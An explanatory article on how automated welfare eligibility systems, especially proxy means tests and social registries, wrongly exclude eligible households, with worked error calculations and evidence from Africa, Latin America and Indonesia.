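# How automated welfare eligibility systems wrongly exclude eligible people

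## What is wrongful exclusion, and how does an automated system cause it?

Social assistance is the food, cash or health cover that governments give to people who have paid no contributions towards it, usually because they are poor, old, disabled or bringing up children. Wrongful exclusion occurs when a programme refuses or removes someone who qualifies under the law and the programme's rules. Officials working from paper files made this mistake too. In an automated eligibility system, software takes over much of their work by scoring households on traits such as housing, comparing government databases, or checking an applicant's identity. Each method uses a proxy for what the rules require, so it excludes some eligible people.

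Such a measurable stand-in is usually called a proxy. Governments use proxies largely because they cannot see incomes. A means test examines an applicant's actual income and assets, but Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016), in *A Poor Means Test?*, judge that most low-income countries lack the administrative capacity to run one. Traits such as education, family size and housing are easier to record than income and harder to fake. *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers* (Devereux, Masset and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Mongolia, where officials preferred a proxy means test because so many herders and poor city dwellers earned their living informally. A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's living standard from observable traits.

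Limited budgets and the fear of leakage, meaning benefits that reach people who should not get them, have the same effect. Brown and colleagues trace the emphasis on leakage to the budget cuts of the 1980s, notably in Latin America, and point out that paying the wrong person costs the treasury money while refusing the right person saves it. An agency under pressure to save money therefore has a financial reason to look for wrongful payments but not for wrongful refusals. A formula also looks like a way to avoid local discretion, which has a poor reputation. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), a World Bank book on how programmes choose recipients, discusses village committees whose members may capture benefits for themselves or their dependants.

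### One application, step by step

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is for people with little or no income. In allAfrica's *Flawed SASSA Grant Algorithms Deepen Inequality and Violate Constitutional Rights* (2026), Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa imagine an unemployed person whose aunt has died. Friends and relatives pay money into the person's bank account for the funeral. After the funeral, the person still has a household to feed and applies online for the grant. The South African Social Security Agency (Sassa) rejects the application because of the bank account.

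Under the legal rule, eligibility depends on whether the applicant has enough to live on. No database records this, so the agency uses the money passing through an account as a proxy. The check has to match the applicant to the right account, add up the deposits and compare the total with a cut-off. If the total is above the cut-off, the agency refuses the application. The applicant can appeal, but running the same check on the same deposits will produce the same refusal, so an appeal helps only if somebody considers evidence that the original check left out, such as what the money was for.

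This can happen even when the bank's records are accurate. Every deposit was real, but the error was counting money collected for a funeral as income.

In a system that scores households, an interviewer records the type of roof, the number of children and the adults' schooling. A formula uses the answers to estimate the household's consumption, and the programme accepts households whose estimate falls below the cut-off.

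### Exclusion error and inclusion error

Researchers measure the two kinds of mistake separately:

Exclusion error = eligible households not selected ÷ all eligible households

Inclusion error = selected households that are not eligible ÷ all selected households

Grosh and colleagues use these formulas, as do Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025) in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, a study of Indonesia. Suppose 200 of a district's 1,000 households are eligible. The programme selects 150 households, 90 of them eligible.

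| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Not eligible | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Exclusion error is 110 ÷ 200, or 55% of eligible households. Inclusion error is 60 ÷ 150, or 40% of households on the programme. The two rates have different denominators. As a share of the ineligible population, the same 60 households make up only 7.5%.

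The programme also classified 830 of the 1,000 households correctly. An agency could truthfully report 83% accuracy while missing more than half of eligible households, because most households are ineligible and most of those are easy to classify. An outsider can therefore learn little about exclusion from a single headline figure. *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget* (Khalisha, 2026) reported that Statistics Indonesia had acknowledged a 23% error rate in the model that estimates household expenditure for the national social registry, the database that Indonesian programmes use to choose recipients. Errors in estimated expenditure don't always exclude eligible families. The number excluded depends on whether the estimates are too high or too low and on how many families are close to a cut-off.

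### The choice of yardstick

Both formulas depend on who counts as "eligible", which analysts define differently. Some use the programme's legal rule, others a fixed poverty line, and others the poorest 20% of the population. Grosh and colleagues show how much this definition matters with an imaginary economy of ten people, with incomes of $6, $8, $11, $15, $21, $25, $30, $40, $50 and $100. The poverty line is $20, so persons 1 to 4 are poor. The government has only $30 to spend and decides to target the poorest two. It pays two people in each of the first three scenarios and all ten in the fourth.

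| Scenario | Who is on the programme | Exclusion / inclusion error, poverty line | Exclusion / inclusion error, poorest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persons 1 and 2 | 50% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 2 | Persons 2 and 3 | 50% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| 3 | Persons 3 and 4 | 50% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | All ten | 0% / 60% | 0% / 80% |

The first three scenarios look identical when measured against the poverty line. But scenario 1 selects exactly the group the government was trying to reach, while scenario 3 selects nobody in that group.

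The exclusion error measured for a real programme also depends on who is counted as eligible. Brazil's Bolsa Escola paid families to keep their children in school. Families qualified if they had a child aged 7 to 14 and an income below R$90 per person. Using a 2004 household survey, Grosh and colleagues calculate an exclusion error of 74% against the poverty line and 67% against the extreme poverty line, but 51% against the programme's own rule. About 40% of the households under the income limit had no child of the right age, so the programme had not wrongly excluded them.

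Strictly speaking, wrongful exclusion means failing to reach people who qualify under a programme's rules. Devereux and colleagues also judge accuracy first against the rules, and treat coverage of the poor as a separate question. They imagine a country that grants a pension to every citizen over 60, where no older person is poor but some younger people are. If the pension reaches everyone over 60 and nobody else, exclusion and inclusion errors are both zero when measured against the law, but both 100% when measured against poverty. The pension misses the poor because of the rule the legislature chose, not because the pension office misapplied it.

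Even with an agreed standard of eligibility, wrongful exclusion is harder to count than the formulas suggest. Some eligible people never apply. Devereux and colleagues would usually count them as excluded, since the cause is so often poor information or a costly procedure. South Africa's Child Support Grant supports this view. Its exclusion error fell from 91% to 42% between 2000 and 2004, mainly because the government ran an enrolment campaign and simplified the application. Surveys can also overstate the problem. Grosh and colleagues give the example of a family that loses its income a few days before the survey interview and is recorded as poor and unserved, though it has not yet applied for anything.

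### Errors and shortages

The district of 1,000 households had 200 eligible households and 150 places. A perfect ranking would have given every place to an eligible household and still left 50 out, an exclusion error of 25%. The programme missed 110 eligible households, 50 because there were too few places and 60 because ineligible households took places.

When a programme has fewer places than eligible people, its lowest possible exclusion error is 1 − (places ÷ eligible people). A programme with places for 20% of the population in a country where 40% are poor will exclude at least 50% of poor people, which is why scenario 1 in the ten-person economy has such a high exclusion error when measured against the poverty line. With places for 10% and a poverty rate of 30%, the minimum is 67%.

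Albania's Ndihme Ekonomika, a means-tested cash programme, shows how a shortage of money can exclude poor households. Devereux and colleagues report that its tests identified the poor accurately, and only 10.1% of households outside the poorest fifth received the money. Yet 62.6% of households in the poorest fifth got nothing, which they attribute to a 25% cut in the programme's budget. A better test would not have provided the money to pay those families. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines the general trade-off between better prediction and other spending. Its mathematical analysis and case study indicate that better prediction is not always the most useful thing to spend money on, and the dispute over budgets and coverage depends partly on that result.

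*Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* points out that the cause of an exclusion makes no difference to the person who goes without the benefit. It adds that, under a fixed budget, each ineligible recipient takes up money that could have helped a poor person, so reducing inclusion errors is a way to reduce exclusion errors. This is the best argument for policing payments to ineligible people. It holds only where the agency gives the freed place to someone else, because removing ineligible recipients does nothing for the people left out if the treasury keeps the savings.

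Whether a shortage also wrongs anyone depends on the law. The 50 households left out have a stronger grievance about the budget if statute entitles all 200 to the benefit than if the programme only ever offered 150 places.

### Where the objective goes wrong

Some exclusions result from the task that designers set for the software, rather than from shortages outside it. Objective misspecification is a mismatch between what a system predicts or optimises and what the programme is for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on general-purpose AI, uses a similar term, goal misspecification, for cases where the goal given to a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of AI safety research priorities, distinguishes specification (defining the behaviour that designers want) from validation (making sure that this definition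 meets the needs of users or society). An eligibility system can match its specification exactly and still refuse eligible people if nobody has validated that specification.

In welfare systems the mismatch enters at four places: the target variable, the weight given to each error, the cut-off and the default.

The target variable is the quantity that developers train a model to predict. If a system applies a fixed rule instead, the quantity that the rule checks serves as the target. *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique of using predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, gives the example of a college that wants to know who will do well and may predict first-year grades, which only roughly correspond to that goal. Similarly, in the case of the funeral collection, Sassa checked deposits to decide who should receive a grant meant for people without means.

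When developers fit a model, they have to choose a loss function, the rule for how much each kind of prediction error counts. Brown and colleagues note that the regression behind most proxy means tests gives errors about poor and rich households the same weight. Changing the weights given to errors can change which option scores better. Grosh and colleagues score the ten-person scenarios against the poorest 20% using two measures from machine learning, both of which run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). On the F1 score, which treats exclusion and inclusion errors equally, scenario 2 scores 0.50 and paying everyone scores 0.33. On the F2 score, which counts one missed person as much as four wrongly included people, scenario 2 still scores 0.50, but paying everyone scores 0.56. Devereux and colleagues cite a proposal by the economists Cornia and Stewart to weight exclusion errors several times more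 heavily than inclusion errors, because failing a person in need does more harm than wasting some money.

The cut-off is the score at which a person passes from eligible to ineligible. An agency can set it at a poverty line and accept everyone below, or it can set a quota and accept the lowest scores until the places run out. Suppose a formula overestimates every income in the ten-person economy by $6. The ranking is still correct, so a quota of four picks the right four people. But a line at $20 excludes person 4, whose income of $15 is estimated at $21, and the exclusion error measured against the poverty line is 25%. If a drought then makes two more people poor, a quota of four still admits only four people, so at least two poor people are excluded.

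Defaults determine what happens to a person when the data are missing, stale or contradictory. In allAfrica's *Sassa Grant Reviews Strand Vulnerable South Africans in Systemic Chaos* (2026), Tamsin Metelerkamp reports that Sassa, looking for fraud, suspended grants without warning and left lawful recipients to queue before dawn at crowded offices to verify themselves. Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Program has a gentler default for recipients whom unrest has driven from their homes. Under the protocol Grosh and colleagues describe, these recipients stay on the payroll for at least a year, during which local offices may not remove or replace them.

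## How does a proxy means test work, and why does it miss the poorest?

At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests to choose who receives benefits, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). These tests usually use a standard regression to estimate the average consumption of households that share a set of traits. The regression is much worse at identifying households far below that average, which include many of a country's poorest people.

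### From a survey to a score

The work starts with a national survey, often of between 2,000 and 10,000 households. Interviewers spend hours recording what each household bought, ate and grew, and analysts total this and divide it by the number of people. They prefer consumption to income because people have less reason to understate it and it varies less over the year, as Grosh and Baker (1995) explain in *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, an early World Bank study of the method. The interviewers also note simple traits of the household, and a regression relates consumption to those traits:

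ln(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Each x is a household trait, such as the number of people in the household, or 1 if the floor is earth and 0 if it isn't. Each b is the weight on that trait, and e is the error, the part of consumption that the traits don't explain. The logarithm, ln, makes a given percentage difference in consumption count the same for poor and rich households. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the usual way to fit the equation, chooses the a and b values that minimize the sum of the squared errors across the survey.

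Once the agency has the weights, it doesn't need to measure consumption again. Interviewers record each applicant's traits, and the agency uses them to calculate the household's predicted log consumption, a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ. It then compares this score with the cut-off.

A proxy means test usually uses between 10 and 30 traits, according to *Targeting the Poorest*, Kidd and Wylde's 2011 study for the Australian aid agency. Brown and colleagues built a "basic" test to match common practice. It uses the type of toilet, floor, walls, roof and cooking fuel; the household's size, age make-up, religion and region; and the sex, education and occupation of its head. The household's village would also be informative, but designers usually have to leave it out because the survey visits only a sample of villages and so provides no weights for the others.

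Some organisations convert the weights into points that a fieldworker can add up on paper. *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (Kshirsagar, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-question scorecard for Zambia on which a thatched roof earns 0 points, iron sheets 7 and cement 10. A printed table converts the total, from 0 to 100, into the probability that the household is poor. The regression behind the scorecard predicts whether a household is poor rather than how much it consumes. When Brown and colleagues tried a yes-or-no target variable on their African data, targeting errors were substantially higher in every case, perhaps because it ignores the difference between a household just below the poverty line and one far below it.

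Analysts also make choices before they run any regression, and some of these choices decide who gets paid. Kidd and Wylde tested the effect of counting each child as half an adult when dividing up a household's consumption. Overall error rates hardly changed, but the adjustment altered the treatment of 8% to 12% of the target households in Rwanda and Indonesia, and more than 16% in Bangladesh. In Sri Lanka's survey, only 344 of more than 5,600 households had a complete set of answers about possessions, so the analysts had to decide what a blank meant.

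### Chile's points card and the World Bank's regression

The method dates from 1980 in Chile, when social workers began visiting homes in poor areas with a form called the Ficha CAS. As Grosh and Baker describe it, the form had fourteen items on location, housing, schooling and work, and scored each answer. Cooking with gas or electricity earned 4 points, coal or paraffin 2, and wood none. The social worker added up the points and could tell the family on the spot whether it qualified. Totals ran from 3 to 133, and a score of 50 or less placed a family in the poorest 5%.

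Chile's designers took their weights from an index of social and economic conditions that they had built from a nutrition survey. Consumption became the target variable only later. The card overestimated rural poverty, and because the formula was public, applicants knew which answers would help them qualify and could bribe a social worker to record them. In 1987, a longer form replaced it, with a secret formula and scores calculated by computer.

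Grosh and Baker apparently coined the term "proxy means test", and they tested the regression version on surveys from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru. In Jamaica they set both the poverty line and the eligibility cut-off at the 30th percentile of household consumption. A formula that used only location identified nobody as poor, because it predicted consumption above the line in every area. Its R², the share of the variation in consumption that the formula explains, was 0.11. Their fullest formula had an R² of 0.41, but it still missed 41% of the poor, and 34% of the people it selected were not poor.

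They acknowledged that OLS is, "strictly speaking", the wrong tool, because minimising squared errors is a different problem from minimising poverty. They used it anyway because it was simple, policymakers knew it, and it could handle a long list of traits.

### Why the estimates are too high for the poorest

OLS gives the same score to all households with the same traits, such as a thatched roof, an earth floor, seven members and a head who never went to school. The score is close to their average consumption, even though some of them are managing and others are going hungry. A household that consumes less than others with the same traits therefore gets an estimate above its true consumption. Most of the very poorest households are in this position, because a household is rarely among the poorest in the country without also being worse off than others like it. OLS usually underestimates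 the consumption of the richest households.

A little algebra shows how large the effect is. OLS predictions are uncorrelated with their errors in the survey used to fit them, so the variances add up:

variance of actual log consumption = variance of predictions + variance of errors

R² is the first term on the right divided by the total. With an R² of 0.53, the predictions have 53% of the variance of actual consumption and √0.53, or 73%, of its standard deviation, so they cluster closer to the average. If log consumption follows a normal distribution, a household whose log consumption is 1 unit below the national average will on average get a score only 0.53 units below it.

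Among households with the same score, average log consumption is about equal to that score, so the regression is unbiased in the usual sense. The bias appears only when households are grouped by actual consumption, which is necessary to see what happens to the poor.

The loss function doesn't correct this, because it weights errors about rich and poor households equally. Brown and colleagues found that, for the poorest 20% of households in the nine countries they studied, predicted consumption was 50% to 100% above actual consumption.

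### A worked example

Suppose log consumption is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the national average. If 20% of people are poor, the poverty line is at −0.842. With an R² of 0.53, the formula's predictions have a standard deviation of √0.53, or 0.728. The poverty line is therefore 0.842 ÷ 0.728, or 1.156, of these smaller standard deviations below the average prediction, so the formula labels only 12.4% of people as poor.

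Actual and predicted consumption have a correlation of 0.728. Under a joint normal distribution, 20% of the population are poor, but only 8.4% are both poor and predicted to be below the line. The test misses the remaining 11.6%, so its exclusion error is 11.6 ÷ 20, or 58%.

The agency could keep the same scores and accept the lowest 20% of them. That moves the cut-off up to −0.613.

| Rule | Selected | Poor and selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
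|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below the poverty line | 12.4% | 8.4% | 58% | 32% |
| Lowest 20% of scores | 20% | 11.7% | 41% | 41% |

Under the second rule, the two errors must be equal. The programme has exactly as many places as there are poor people, so every poor person it misses leaves a place for someone who isn't poor.

A proxy means test is more likely to miss the nearly poor than the poorest, but it still misses many of the poorest. In this example, a household just under the line has a 79% chance of scoring above it. For a household at the fifth percentile, poorer than 95% of the population, the chance is 48%. Grosh and Baker's fullest formula showed a similar pattern in Jamaica. Half of the poor people it missed were in the tenth of the population just below the poverty line, and 17% were in the poorest tenth. That 17% works out at about a fifth of everyone in the poorest tenth.

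The choice of rule matters much less when the poverty line is nearer the middle of the distribution. When 40% of people are poor, the formula labels 36% as poor. Exclusion error is 33% if the agency uses the poverty line as the cutoff and 29% if it selects the 40% of people with the lowest scores.

### Nine African countries

Real consumption data don't exactly follow a normal distribution. Brown and colleagues fitted their basic test to surveys from nine countries, with samples ranging from 2,650 households in Uganda to 10,265 in Burkina Faso. They counted the poorest 20% of people in each country as poor, then compared each household's score with its recorded consumption.

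| Country | R² | Labelled poor | Exclusion error, fixed line | Inclusion error, fixed line | Both errors, lowest 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 0.64 | 8% | 75% | 40% | 52% |
| Ethiopia | 0.32 | 2% | 95% | 52% | 62% |
| Ghana | 0.56 | 12% | 63% | 35% | 43% |
| Malawi | 0.57 | 4% | 88% | 43% | 55% |
| Mali | 0.42 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Niger | 0.63 | 5% | 88% | 54% | 58% |
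| Nigeria | 0.58 | 12% | 55% | 33% | 39% |
| Tanzania | 0.59 | 6% | 82% | 40% | 51% |
| Uganda | 0.50 | 10% | 66% | 36% | 46% |
| Average | 0.53 | 8% | 81% | 48% | 51% |

In Mali, the formula labelled only one household in the sample as poor, and that household was not poor. But its scores ranked households about as well as Malawi's did. Selecting the 20% of households with the lowest scores would have found 45% of Mali's poor.

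Much of the 81% average exclusion error arises because the formula labels so few people as poor. It selects 8% of the population when 20% are poor, so it would miss 60% of poor people even if everyone it selected were poor. Selecting the 20% of people with the lowest scores reduces exclusion error to 51%, but the programme then has to pay about two and a half times as many recipients.

These averages come from the 2016 working paper. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) cites lower ones from the version published in 2018, about 72% for exclusion and 37% for inclusion. In a short 2017 article for the IMF's magazine, Brown and her co-authors wrote that the tests count 40% of nonpoor households as poor. This must be a mistake, because tests that label about 8% of everyone as poor cannot mislabel 40% of the nonpoor. The figure makes sense only as a share of the households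 selected. All these results favor the method in one respect, because the researchers tested the formula on the same consumption data they had used to fit it.

A high R² did not guarantee a low exclusion error. Burkina Faso and Niger had the best-fitting regressions, but their tests missed far more of the poor than Nigeria's did. Within the poorest 20%, the same traits explained only 11% of the variation in consumption in Burkina Faso and Niger, compared with 20% in Nigeria. Some drop is expected in any narrow group, because consumption varies less within it. But the gap between countries suggests that a formula can fit well overall because it separates well-off households from everyone else, which does little to identify the poorest.

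With the line set at the poorest 40%, exclusion error averaged 36% and inclusion error 31%. Selecting the lowest 40% of scores instead gave an average error of 32%. The worked example came close to these figures but underestimated the error for the poorest 20%.

Survey errors seem to explain few of the misses. A household that forgot to report half its food would look poor in the survey, so a score that correctly rated it as not poor would be counted as missing a poor household. Brown and colleagues had repeat surveys of the same households for five countries, so they averaged each household's consumption over time to reduce the effect of such mistakes. On a simple average across the five countries, inclusion error fell from 41% to 33%, but exclusion error fell only from 77% to 76%.

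Brown and colleagues also used the repeat surveys to imitate the delay between fitting a formula and using it, applying weights from one survey round to traits recorded one or two years later. At a fixed line, exclusion error rose from 55% to 96% in Nigeria and fell from 88% to 24% in Malawi. Under the lowest-20% rule, it rose only from 39% to 48% in Nigeria and from 55% to 59% in Malawi. The fixed-line results probably changed more because a general rise or fall in predicted consumption moves many households across the line together but leaves their ranking much as it was. Real delays are often longer. For one widely used scorecard, they found an average gap of 3.9 years between the survey and the release of the formula.

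*A very poor means test?* finds the same contrast for systematic errors in measured consumption. These measurement errors raise targeting errors by 10% to 34% when a programme uses a fixed poverty line of $1.25 a day, but have little effect when it selects the poorest 30%.

### Changing the loss function

If OLS gives the poor too little weight, one remedy is to fit the formula with a different method. Brown and colleagues tried two alternatives.

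Quantile regression estimates a chosen point in the distribution of consumption among households with the same traits, while OLS estimates the average. Brown and colleagues set that point at the poverty rate. If 20% of people are poor, a household's score is the consumption level that one in five households with its traits fall below. The household then scores under the poverty line if it has at least a one-in-five chance of being poor. With OLS, when errors are symmetric, that chance must in effect be at least one in two. The lower threshold is right for an agency that thinks missing a poor household is four times as bad as paying a nonpoor one.

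Poverty-weighted regression fits the formula using only poor households, or poor households and those somewhat above the poverty line. The results below are for the poorest 20%, averaged over the nine countries.

| Method | Exclusion error, fixed line | Inclusion error, fixed line | Both errors, lowest 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 81% | 48% | 51% |
| Quantile regression | 19% | 62% | 51% |
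| Weighted, poor households only | 0.4% | 78% | 66% |
| Weighted, poor plus the next 20% | 16% | 67% | 55% |

At a fixed line, quantile regression excludes fewer poor people than OLS, but its error rates imply that it labels roughly 42% of the population as poor, compared with 8% for OLS. When each method has to pick 20% of the population, they do equally well on average, though in Mali quantile regression has a higher error rate (63% against 55%).

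If the errors have the same spread for every household, the quantile score is the OLS score minus a constant, which is 0.577 in the worked example, so the ranking of households doesn't change. The lower scores put 36% of people below the line, with an exclusion error of 20% and an inclusion error of 55%, fairly close to what Brown and colleagues measured. An agency could get the same result by keeping OLS and raising the cut-off. Grosh and Baker did that in Jamaica, moving the cut-off from the 30th to the 40th percentile of consumption. The share of the poor whom the formula missed fell from 41% to just over 30%, while the share of benefits going to the nonpoor rose from 34% to just under 40%.

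Fitting the formula only to poor households has a much larger effect. The regression then estimates what a household would consume if it were poor, so almost everyone scores below the line. The inclusion error is 78%, barely better than the 80% that would result from paying everyone. The ranking also gets worse, presumably because the regression is fitted without the households it is supposed to distinguish from the poor.

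Grosh and Baker had reported a more encouraging result from a similar idea. When they fitted their Jamaican formula to the poorest half of the population, it missed only 13% of the poor, and 28% of benefits went to people who were not poor. But they also tested the formula only on that half, so it could not select anyone from the richer half by mistake. Even paying everyone in the test would have sent just 40% of benefits to people who were not poor. They argued that better-off people might not bother to apply. The result offers some reassurance if an agency expects them to stay away, but not if it scores every household in a national registry.

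Brown and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2018 version that poverty-focused methods such as quantile regression "generally do better". That is fair if the aim is to reduce poverty with a fixed budget and the programme can choose how many people to pay. They simulated equal payments to everyone selected, with a budget equal to the total shortfall of the poor below the poverty line. Payments to people selected by quantile regression cut the poverty rate from 20% to 15.5%, compared with 16.3% using OLS. The OLS result was only slightly better than that of paying the whole population equally. Quantile regression was no better at ranking people, so the gain came from spreading the money over more of them.

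### The limit set by weak information

In the African surveys, OLS with a fixed line missed an average of 81% of the poorest 20%. Selecting the 20% with the lowest scores instead reduced that average to 51%. Roughly 30 percentage points of the error therefore came from comparing predictions, which are bunched together, with a line set for real consumption. An agency can remove that part of the error without collecting new data, provided it can pay the extra recipients. None of the alternative loss functions substantially reduced the other 51 points.

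Methods designed to reduce poverty directly have mostly done little better than the ordinary OLS test. Brown and colleagues used a computer to search for the payments, based on the same traits, that would most reduce the Watts index, a measure of poverty that gives more weight to the poorest. Those payments lowered the index from 0.067 to 0.049, while equal payments to the households selected by the OLS test lowered it to 0.048. Grosh and Baker compared OLS with an algorithm designed to minimise poverty, using five traits in Jamaica. The algorithm missed fewer of the poor (42% against 48%) but paid more of the nonpoor, and the effects on poverty were nearly identical. With only one trait, rural or urban residence, the algorithm did far better because OLS again found nobody poor.

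*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) repeats the exercise with modern methods and surveys from 34 countries. When every recipient got the same payment, choosing recipients with a proxy means test did about as well as choosing them with a rule trained directly on a measure of poverty, as long as the payment was the right size.

Varying the amounts can achieve more. Paying each household its predicted shortfall treats an uncertain estimate as exact, and it barely reduced poverty in Brown and colleagues' simulations. Yamin kept the OLS predictions and changed only the payments, taking account of how precise each estimate was. With the same budget, his rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as paying the predicted shortfalls did. It closed 24.5% of the distance between no programme and a perfectly informed one, compared with 14.6% for the simpler rule, on a measure that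 penalises both remaining poverty and overpayment.

Using more traits helps a little. When Brown and colleagues nearly doubled the number of variables, adding possessions, electricity, the water source and crowding, the average R² rose to 0.61. Exclusion error fell from 81% to 64% at the fixed line and from 51% to 46% under the lowest-20% rule. Adding facts about the community helped modestly, while questions about food shortages and recent shocks, which only some of the surveys included, made a negligible difference.

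The test is inaccurate partly because the answers it relies on are coarse. Brown and colleagues point out that a new refrigerator and a failing thirty-year-old one both count as a refrigerator. Kidd and Wylde make the same criticism about households with one cow and households with a hundred. In the four countries they studied (Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka), R² ranged from 0.37 to 0.57. Selecting the lowest 20% of scores produced errors of 44% to 55%, and selecting the lowest 10% produced errors of 57% to 71%. The poorest households had such similar scores that they were hard to tell apart.

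*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates the extra cost of relying on household traits instead of knowing each household's consumption. Its best policy that favours poorer households would reduce extreme poverty to 1% in each of the 34 countries for $211 billion a year. If governments could observe every household's consumption, they could close the same amount of the poverty gap for about a quarter of that.

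## How many eligible people do proxy means tests leave out in practice?

The simulations for nine African countries scored every household in a survey, using answers that interviewers had just collected. A running programme has to find poor households before it can score them, and it may then rely on the same answers for years. To see how many of the poor such a programme reaches, researchers use national surveys that record what families consume and which benefits they receive. *Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) examined 42 schemes in 25 countries this way. Nineteen of the schemes used proxy means tests, and on average these missed 60% of the households they should have reached.

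Kidd and Athias argue for universal benefits over poverty tests, but they allow for small budgets when measuring error. They subtracted the benefit from each recipient household's income or consumption, ranked households from poorest to richest, and checked which were on the programme. If a programme paid 16% of households with children, they counted the poorest 16% of those households as its intended recipients, so a shortage of places cannot explain the errors.

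These figures cover all the poor households a programme misses, including those that score above the cut-off and those that never apply. Refusals that are wrong under the programme's own rules could be much less common.

The table covers ten of the 19 schemes. Its last column shows the exclusion error that would result from choosing recipients at random, which is 100% minus the programme's coverage.

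| Programme | Share of relevant households paid | Exclusion error | Error of a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, Asignaciones Familiares | 45% | 29% | 55% |
| Philippines, Pantawid | 23% | 48% | 77% |
| Colombia, Familias en Acción | 23% | 59% | 77% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | 20% | 69% | 80% |
| Mexico, Prospera | 18% | 54% | 82% |
| Peru, Juntos | 16% | 46% | 84% |
| Pakistan, Benazir Income Support Programme | 8% | 73% | 92% |
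| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | 7% | 82% | 93% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 96% | 93% |
| Ghana, Livelihood Empowerment Against Poverty | 1% | 95% | 99% |

Guatemala's Mi Bono Seguro, which paid poor families with children, had the highest exclusion error of any proxy means test in the review. Selecting families at random would have done about as well. A public works programme in Rwanda had an even higher error, missing 97% of its intended recipients, but it relied on communities to choose participants instead of a formula.

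The 19 also include two Indian schemes that relied on a simple scorecard, which India had developed without statistical analysis, and on a register with a history of reported corruption. Leaving them out hardly changes the average.

### Why small programmes have high errors

Some of the most alarming figures mostly reflect how few places a programme has. Ghana's programme missed 97% of the poorest fifth of households, but it had places for only about 1% of all households, so it would have missed at least 95% of that group even with perfect targeting. Limited places are a sound defence of a small programme when its errors are measured against a fixed poverty line. The defence is weaker against Kidd and Athias's main measure, which sets the size of the target group equal to the number of places.

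A programme's size still affects its exclusion error under that measure, because the poorest 7% of households are harder to pick out than the poorest 45%. Ghana's programme reached about 5% of its intended recipients and Guatemala's reached 4%, so their exclusion errors are almost the same. But a lottery would have reached 1% in Ghana and 7% in Guatemala. Size also matters within countries. Mexico's Prospera missed 54% of its intended recipients nationally but almost 90% in its worst region, and its errors tended to be highest where it paid the fewest households.

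Comparing programmes with simulations helps to separate the effect of their size from other failings. In *Exclusion by design*, Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017) calculated that the formulas of six countries would typically miss about 60% of the intended recipients of a programme aimed at the poorest 10%, and about 50% for one aimed at the poorest 20%. Programmes in Peru and the Philippines had roughly these error rates in practice. Kenya's programme, which had places for 20% of households, did much worse. Pakistan's programme paid 8% of families and missed 73% of its intended recipients. Most of that error seems to have come from the formula itself, which the same researchers estimated would miss about 67% of the poorest 10%.

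Kidd and colleagues also collected exclusion errors from other studies, ranging from about 50% to 93%. The figures are hard to compare because the studies used different target groups. The 93% is for Indonesia's Program Keluarga Harapan, measured against the poorest 5% of households. Georgia's test missed about 50% of its target group when researchers ranked households by consumption, and about 66% when they ranked them by income.

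A household that one programme misses may receive help from another. Grosh and colleagues find in their survey data that social assistance of all kinds reaches 54% of the poorest fifth of people. That is a larger share than most of the single programmes in the table reach, but 46% of the poorest fifth still receive no social assistance.

### Households that nobody registered

A programme that chooses recipients from a social registry cannot select a household that is missing from it. Grosh and colleagues report that about a quarter of the registries in one group of studies listed at least 75% of households, while another quarter listed less than 10%. A registry that lists 10% of households can include at most half of the poorest 20%.

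Some households are never assessed because interviewers do not reach them or because they do not know about the programme or where to apply. In Lusaka, Zambia, interviewers took so long to find houses that they often managed only three a day, and they ran out of time before visiting many of them. In Nicaragua, day labourers were often out when interviewers called. In urban Mexico, where families had to apply, about 25% of eligible households had not heard of Progresa, as Prospera was then called, and another 14% did not know where to register. Kidd and colleagues, who give these examples, add that owning a car improved a Mexican family's chances of getting onto the programme, presumably because it made the registration centre easier to reach.

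The best evidence on how much registration contributes to exclusion comes from Indonesia. In 2012 the government created the Unified Database, a registry meant to list the poorest 40% of households. Officials used the 2010 census to predict which households were poor and drew up a list of about 27 million. Communities then removed 7.7 million as not poor and suggested others, which added 8.4 million. Officials scored the roughly 25 million households in the final registry using a separate formula for each district.

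In *Finding the Poor vs. Measuring their Poverty*, Bah, Bazzi and colleagues (2017) matched this registry to an independent survey of 5,682 households with an expectant mother or a child under 16 in six districts. The survey recorded each household's consumption and the traits used in the formula, so the researchers could also score families who were not in the registry. They simulated who would receive a health-fee waiver and a cash transfer, first using the registry and then scoring every household, with the same number of places each time.

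| Programme and group | Missed, using the registry | Missed, scoring every household |
|---|---|---|
| Health waiver, poorest 10% | 48.4% | 33.5% |
| Health waiver, poorest 30% | 52.6% | 45.2% |
| Cash transfer, poorest 10% | 53.7% | 40.5% |
| Cash transfer, poorest 30% | 57.6% | 51.1% |

Bah and colleagues find that surveying everyone would cut exclusion from the health waiver by about a third among the poorest 10%. Among the poorest 30%, it would cut exclusion by 14% for the waiver and 11% for the cash transfer.

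Even if officials scored every household, a third of the poorest 10% would still not get the health waiver, because the formula ranked them as better off than they were. The waiver had places for 33% of the households in the sample, enough to cover all of the poorest 10%. Scoring caused more of this group's exclusion than registration did.

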